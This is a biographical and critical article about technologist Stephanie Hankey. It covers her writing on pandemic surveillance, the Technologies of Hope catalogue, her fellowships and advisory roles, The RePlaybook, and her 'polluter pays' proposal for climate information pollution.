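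But they go too far in dismissing privacy, since one of the essay's few hopeful examples is Max Schrems, the Austrian student who took Facebook to the European Court of Justice over privacy and won. The essay is also unreliable on some facts. It calls the genetic testing company 23andMe "Google-owned", when Google was only an investor. They decline to propose solutions and instead ask for a "constructive critique" in which philosophers, lawyers and ordinary citizens judge technologies alongside engineers. They do point to the Syrian Archive, which preserved over 600,000 videos of the war and adapted recognition software to identify weapons instead of faces.

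### The pandemic

In 2020 governments began using behavioural data on a scale that made the argument urgent. *The Behavioral Data Debate We Need* (Hankey, 2020), published that June on the commentary site Project Syndicate, took South Korea as its main case. The country's system for tracing people with Covid-19 linked phone locations, travel histories, health data, police camera footage and records from dozens of credit card companies. The authorities then sent local residents messages about the movements of people who had tested positive, which revealed visits to karaoke bars, short-stay hotels and gay clubs.

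Hankey argued that very little of this technology was new. Companies and governments had been building the parts for years, which is why a country could connect them almost overnight. She wrote that the easy framing of the matter as surveillance and privacy would leave out who owns the insights, who makes decisions with them and what politics guide those decisions.

She took the public-health case seriously. The Korean system reportedly cut the time needed to trace a person's contacts from a day to ten minutes. Because the disease spreads before people feel ill, those hours can determine whether a contact infects anyone else. She asked why countries wouldn't use existing systems if they could save thousands of lives. Ferretti and Vayena, health ethicists at ETH Zurich, also saw great potential in digital surveillance of epidemics. They agreed with her that the debate had concentrated on privacy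 while other issues "remained in the shadows".

A month later, in *The Behavioural Surveillance Dilemma*, a second essay for the Böll Foundation, Hankey (2020) called the positions of both the advocates and the critics of these measures "valid". The advocates say that patchy data gives poor results, so a system must cover nearly everybody to work. The critics remember the powers that governments took after the 11 September 2001 attacks and were slow to give back. These positions are hard to reconcile because more complete data is both more useful to health officials and easier to abuse.

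She mentions projects in Norway and the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh as failures that pushed governments towards larger systems. The news reports she links to differ slightly from her account. Ordinary privacy concerns stopped or interrupted both projects. Norway withdrew its app after a warning from the privacy regulator, and Madhya Pradesh took its app offline after it leaked personal data. Hankey was more careful about privacy here than in 2017, describing it as a precondition for freedoms such as speech and assembly.

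### Technologies of Hope

That summer Hankey and Tuszynski published Technologies of Hope, an online catalogue of 100 products marketed as responses to the pandemic. They made it during a residency on artificial intelligence run by Onassis Stegi, an arts centre in Athens. In an interview about the project (Hankey and Dragona, *Technologies of Hope*), Hankey explains that they found about 200 technologies and tried to choose one example of each kind. They may have left out 20 or 30 companies for crowd temperature scanning alone. The catalogue therefore shows the variety of products on sale, but not how common each one was.

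It sorts the products by whether they observe, sense, mitigate or modify. They range from cough detectors and drones to a device that buzzes when its wearer touches their face too often. Many were old products with a new purpose, which Hankey calls the "pandemic pivot". For example, companies that made equipment for house arrest offered it for enforcing quarantine.

She also explains in the interview why she finds individual privacy too narrow a frame. A health app may really help a person manage their condition. But such software learns from thousands or millions of people, and for the company or government running it, the value lies in "the patterns that all the users create". Someone who opts out protects their own records but hardly affects those patterns. The operator can still use them to decide how workers may move around a building or which neighbourhood to restrict, and those decisions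 also apply to the person who opted out.

This argument strongly supports adding collective rules to individual consent, but it gives less support to her claim that "we have moved beyond notions of privacy and protection". Germany's contact-tracing app stored the record of encounters on people's own phones, so it could warn users without giving the government a central record of who had met whom. The designers did this to protect privacy, and it also prevented the concentration of power that worries her.

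The catalogue contains little information on whether the products worked. Hankey considers the companies' explanations and images of them at least as important, because she wanted an archive of how people thought in a crisis. On the project's website, *100 Pandemic Technologies*, Tactical Tech acknowledges that some are "essential breakthroughs" and others a distraction, but leaves visitors to decide which are which. The project received an honorary mention at the Prix Ars Electronica in 2021 under the longer title *Technologies of Hope & Fear*.

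Hankey told Dragona that they had first researched artificial intelligence in several kinds of crisis, including climate change and natural disasters, but kept coming back to the pandemic. Tactical Tech returned to the wider subject in 2022 with Everything Will Be Fine, an exhibition about how technology shapes the way people understand and respond to climate change, pandemics and political polarisation. It included works by over 60 artists, researchers and technologists. Tactical Tech counts over 13,000 visitors, a figure that combines people who saw the exhibition outdoors with those who opened it online.

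## Which posts and honours has she held, and what does she do now?

### Fellowships and teaching

The earliest personal honour in Hankey's biographies is her Ashoka Fellowship, to which Ashoka confirms it elected her in 2013. It chose her for persuading civil society organisations to settle on a goal before picking a digital tool. By then, in its view, she had become "a critical voice and energetic skeptic" in a field she had helped to build. The Bureau of European Design Associations (BEDA), which lists her as an expert on AI and digital ethics, says instead that she received the fellowship for her work on critical thinking and digital literacy. That seems to describe the exhibitions better, and they began three years after Ashoka elected her.

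In the academic year 2016–17 she was an affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. Affiliates had a looser tie to the centre than fellows did. They took part from institutions around the world, while the centre expected fellows to work mainly in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The centre announced what most of its new fellows would do there, but published only the names of its eighteen new affiliates, including Hankey. In the same academic year, she and Tuszynski opened the first Glass Room in New York.

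The Oxford Internet Institute lists her as a Visiting Industry Fellow from September 2017 to August 2018. The biography on the same page calls her a Visiting Industry Associate, as does the institute's Programme on Democracy and Technology, which lists her as a former member. The two titles almost certainly refer to one appointment. The programme studies how people use technology to manipulate public opinion, which fitted her organisation's investigation of the influence industry. Her report on data in political campaigns was presented at the House of Lords in July 2018, during her year at Oxford.

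Tactical Tech also says that she sat on the "European Expert Panel on Digitalisation and Sustainability". The panel was the core of Digitalization for Sustainability, a research network funded by the Robert Bosch Foundation, and was not an EU body. According to the network, the panel had fifteen members, both researchers and practitioners, and worked mainly between September 2020 and December 2022. Its task was to develop a vision of how digital technology could support environmental and social goals.

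The panel's 2022 biography of Hankey lists four interests: political campaigning and misinformation, technology in young people's lives, the use of AI and big data in "short and long emergencies", and ethics in the design of technology that scales. Climate change may well have been one of the long emergencies, but the biography did not yet present it as the main theme of her work.

In the autumn of 2021 she became a Loeb Fellow at Harvard's Graduate School of Design, a much bigger commitment than her earlier connection with Harvard. The university describes the fellowship as a one-year residency in which mid-career people do research, sit in on courses and organise workshops. Miglietti, Janik and Epstein (2022), in *Meet the Loeb Fellowship Class of 2022*, report that the school chose ten fellows from 134 candidates. Most of the others worked on cities, housing or land, including the founder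 of the London School of Architecture and the founder of a public housing association in New York. Hankey later returned for a Loeb symposium, where she spoke about how digital technology shapes the public debate about climate change.

She has also taught at FH Potsdam, a university of applied sciences near Berlin. The Design Council, a British organisation that promotes design, and re:publica (2024) both give her subject as "provocation and intervention design". The name suggests making things that start an argument, as The Glass Room did. FH Potsdam's profile of her confirms the connection but gives no job title or dates. Tactical Tech calls her a former "Dual Professor", probably a part-time post for someone who also works outside the university, while the byline of a 2025 article lists her as a visiting professor. She was teaching there by May 2024, when re:publica published her biography,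 and presumably still was in mid-2025.

The Rockefeller Foundation (2025) named her in March as one of 105 people from 33 countries who would stay at its Bellagio Center in Italy that year. Each resident gets about a month there to work on a project. The foundation did not announce what Hankey's was, and Tactical Tech describes it on the same page both as developing *The RePlaybook*, a guide she was editing, and as studying critical approaches to climate and AI. She could easily have done some of both. But a month is short for editing a book of nearly 300 pages by dozens of contributors, so she must have done much of that work elsewhere.

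Mozilla's Rise25 award, which might be mistaken for another of her honours, went to Tuszynski in 2023.

### Advisory work and design ethics

Hankey's advisory work is less clearly documented than her fellowships. Her biographies name several clients but give no dates, and their descriptions of what she did sometimes differ.

One client was the Ellen MacArthur Foundation, a British charity that promotes a circular economy, in which companies keep materials in use instead of throwing them away. Tactical Tech and the Design Council both call her a senior strategic advisor to the foundation. BEDA also credits her with leading the development of the foundation's strategy for 2030. That would have been a substantial job, so it is odd that the other two don't mention it.

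Sources also differ on her role in the New European Bauhaus, an EU initiative to make buildings and public spaces greener and more attractive. The Design Council calls her a mentor, while Tactical Tech lists the initiative among the organisations she has served as a strategic consultant. The two descriptions may refer to the same work, but mentoring individual projects is a smaller task than advising on the whole programme.

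The Design Council lists her among its people, under headings that include policy design and AI. This confirms her connection to the council, but not what she has done for it. Tactical Tech's own biography of her is the public source for her connections to Google and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security body of 57 states, but it gives little beyond their names.

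Hankey's Google work was on design ethics. Designers practise it by asking, while they can still change a product, how it will affect people, including those who never use it. The last of the four interests in her 2022 biography was "Society as User". The phrase plays on the habit in interaction design, the field she trained in, of watching individual users to check whether they can finish a task without getting lost. A product can normally be tested this way, pass every test and still do harm.

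The lending services that Hankey and Tuszynski criticised in 2017 are a good example. An applicant may find the app quick and clear, but no usability test would detect its effect on what other people dare to post, because the test ends when the applicant gets an answer.

Scale makes the problem worse. A fault that affects one user in a thousand will probably not turn up in a trial with fifty people, but it will affect a million people on a platform with a billion users. If designers treated society as the user, they would have to ask what happens when nearly everyone has the product, and who else might want the data it collects.

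Advising Google on this is awkward for Hankey, whose exhibition offered workshops on leaving Google. But it is defensible, because only the people who build such products can change them before release, and Tactical Tech took The Glass Room to San Francisco partly to reach them. How independent she was would depend on the terms of her contract and on whether Google changed anything because of her advice, and neither is public.

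She still offers this kind of advice. BEDA announces in *What We Do* that its members can book experts for their events from October 2026, as part of a project on digital ethics, accessibility and design for the planet.

### From elections to climate

Hankey is now co-director of Tactical Tech and leads its work on technology and climate, which BEDA calls the Climate and AI Initiative. The work grew partly out of the research on elections. In 2024 Tactical Tech's influence industry project held the Digital Influence and Climate Friction Gathering for 35 researchers, journalists, artists and organisers from 14 countries. They discussed how companies and political groups use digital persuasion to delay climate action, and how people in different professions could respond together.

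The Swedish Postcode Lottery Foundation helped pay for the meeting. It also funded *The RePlaybook*, which Tactical Tech launched in September 2025 as a free digital book. A print edition was out by January 2026.

### The RePlaybook

Hankey edited the book, which has 30 chapters in 285 pages and a foreword by Elisa Morgera, the UN Special Rapporteur on climate change. The chapters come from specialists such as Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat. The book's web page, Tactical Tech's *The RePlaybook*, lists its readers as communicators, campaigners, journalists and researchers. Tactical Tech's *Call for partners* (2026) adds local decision-makers.

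The first of its three parts explains how to find out who is saying what about climate change and who pays for it, including how to trace a false story back through the people who passed it on and how to map political and commercial advertising on climate. The second part covers the platforms, including their regulation, TikTok's recommendations, and the choice of independent tools. The third advises people on how to communicate despite these problems. One of its chapters returns to the concerns of Security in-a-Box, covering the harassment and surveillance of people who defend land and forests.

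In the first part, Maria Amelie and Max Voievoda of the fact-checking company Factiverse explain one method, real-time monitoring. They note that climate misinformation "thrives on speed, confusion, and emotional manipulation". A correction that appears a week after a flood reaches few of the people who saw the original claim, and by then many of them have made up their minds. A monitoring team therefore follows online discussion during the crisis, looks for false claims as they emerge, and tries to answer them close to where they started.

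A team that works quickly may have to respond before the facts are known, though. When the power failed across Spain and Portugal in April 2025, people blamed renewable energy before any official investigation could establish the cause. A team monitoring the discussion could only have said that there was no evidence for the claim, because nobody knew yet whether it was true. That answer is accurate but much less satisfying to share than an explanation.

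In the third part, Matthew Phillips of the campaign group Global Optimism asks whether climate stories could shift attention from "a loud minority" to "the 89 percent" who want more climate action. On this view, communicators should spend less time countering false claims and more time making existing support visible. An organisation can do both, but a small one with a single communications officer may have to choose.

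The early praise for the book comes mostly from people close to it. The Solutions Journalism Network calls it "beautifully designed and thoughtfully curated" in *The RePlaybook*, but singles out a chapter by Meenal Thakur, whom the book credits under the network's name. EU DisinfoLab, a group that studies disinformation, also had a contributor in the book. Its *Scroll Stop Verify* announces a webinar in which Hankey presented the book's findings alongside an official from the European Commission's climate department. The Commission's presence is a better sign of outside interest, although its official was there to present a separate campaign.

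### Should platforms pay for information pollution?

Hankey set out the political argument behind this work in *Information Pollution Is Undermining Climate Progress* (2025), a commentary for Project Syndicate that the Taipei Times reprinted. She wrote it with Lili Fuhr, who directs the Fossil Economy Program at the Center for International Environmental Law.

Fuhr and Hankey write that climate activists long expected people to demand action once they could see the damage. The damage is now visible, and polls show strong support for bold measures. But people learn about the damage through platforms and media that a few powerful companies control. These companies earn money from attention, so they gain from whatever holds it, including outrage and "AI slop" (cheap machine-made content). Data brokers, who trade in personal information, use people's views on climate to infer their politics.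 Advertisers can then target people by political camp, which pushes the camps further apart.

Fuhr and Hankey prefer the word "pollution" because they think "misinformation" no longer conveys the scale of the problem or points to a remedy. Correcting false posts one at a time doesn't stop the problem at its source if a business model keeps producing them.

They cite three recent disasters as evidence. After the 2024 floods in Valencia, genuine photographs of cars piled up in muddy streets looked so unreal that people debated whether they were fake. During that year's Atlantic hurricane season, Instagram and TikTok users went from filming the destruction to spreading stories about weather manipulation. The third case is the Iberian power cut. They add that such rumours often lead to threats against scientists and activists, some of whom then avoid the subject.

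These cases show convincingly that false or unfounded claims spread fast in an emergency. They show less about AI, because the hurricane posts came from ordinary users and Fuhr and Hankey don't trace the rumours about the power cut to AI either. Only the Valencia case involves AI directly, and there the problem was that people doubted real pictures. Fuhr and Hankey's main claim is that polluted information leads governments to delay or drop climate measures, but they don't name a measure that this happened to.

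The polls are a difficulty too, because if most people still want bold action after years of misinformation, then misinformation has not changed most people's minds, and governments must be holding back for other reasons. Fuhr and Hankey partly answer this by saying that opposition comes mostly from a loud minority whom the platforms amplify. A minister who sees that hostility every day could easily conclude that a carbon tax would lose the next election, despite the polls. This is plausible, but the article gives no evidence about what politicians believe.

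Fuhr and Hankey propose a remedy from environmental law, the "polluter pays" principle, under which whoever causes pollution pays to prevent it and clean it up. They want to apply this to technology companies and advertisers, and to stop climate disinformation from earning money. They welcome the EU's new rules on digital services, competition, data protection and AI as a first step. But they write that it is unclear how well those rules will work, and that enforcement stops at Europe's borders.

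The trouble with the comparison is that an inspector can measure the mercury in a river, while somebody has to judge whether a post is pollution. That judgement is easy for a story about secret weather weapons, but much harder for an early guess about a power cut or an attack on a badly designed climate policy. A platform that is liable for its mistakes would probably remove anything doubtful. This could also hurt activists, who make angry and disputed claims too, and a hostile government could use the same law against them.

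Fuhr and Hankey reply that freedom of expression includes a right to receive "accurate, undistorted information" as well as a right to speak. This only partly answers the objection. International human rights law protects the freedom to receive information and ideas of all kinds, not just accurate ones, and somebody would still have to decide what counts as distorted.

Their attack on the business model gives them a better defence. A government could tax targeted advertising, or limit the sale of data about people's political views, without judging any individual post. It would be taxing how companies make money from attention, and people could still say what they liked. But such a tax would fall equally on platforms that handle climate information well and badly, so it would lose much of the point of making the polluter pay. They do not explain how to calculate the charge or who would collect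 it. The idea is stronger as a reason for climate groups and digital rights groups to work together, which is what they finally call for, than as a policy.

Hankey's language also hardened. In 2017 she and Tuszynski used "technofix" neutrally, but in 2025 she and Fuhr called on activists to resist "speculative technofixes like geoengineering" (deliberate, large-scale attempts to alter the climate).

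### The 2026 talk and the book on climate and AI

In March 2026 Hankey returned to the subject in a talk called "Climate Influence and the Information Ecosystem". It was part of an online course described in Tactical Tech's *Climate and Political Influence in The Age of Information Crises* (2026). The course ran from 17 to 19 March and combined talks with exercises and time for participants to exchange methods. Tactical Tech had invited journalists, researchers and civil society investigators to apply through its newsletter, *In The Loop January 2026* (2026). The EU helped pay for the course through a project to strengthen independent media in Europe, and the Swedish Postcode Lottery Foundation contributed again.

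According to Tactical Tech's *In The Loop August 2026* (2026), Hankey described how the climate and information crises are unfolding at the same time and argued that "climate information integrity" could help society regain control over decisions about its future. The phrase means keeping information about climate accurate and reliable, which restates the complaint about pollution as a goal.

Other speakers covered parts of the same argument. Harriet Kingaby of the Conscious Advertising Network explained how algorithms and advertising reward content that makes people angry, and Higgins spoke about verification. Both had contributed to *The RePlaybook*. Miguel Pinheiro, a scientist and documentary filmmaker, approached the subject less directly, using cacao to examine how European regulation and certification schemes, and stories about climate, affect the daily lives of people in the Amazon.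 Tactical Tech published recordings of the talks in August.

Hankey is also writing a book on climate and AI with Adrienne Russell of the University of Washington, another contributor to *The RePlaybook*. Tactical Tech has announced the book for 2026. In August 2026, the biography published with the recording in *Climate Influence and the Information Ecosystem* (Hankey, 2026) still listed it as forthcoming, and it does not appear to have come out by early December.
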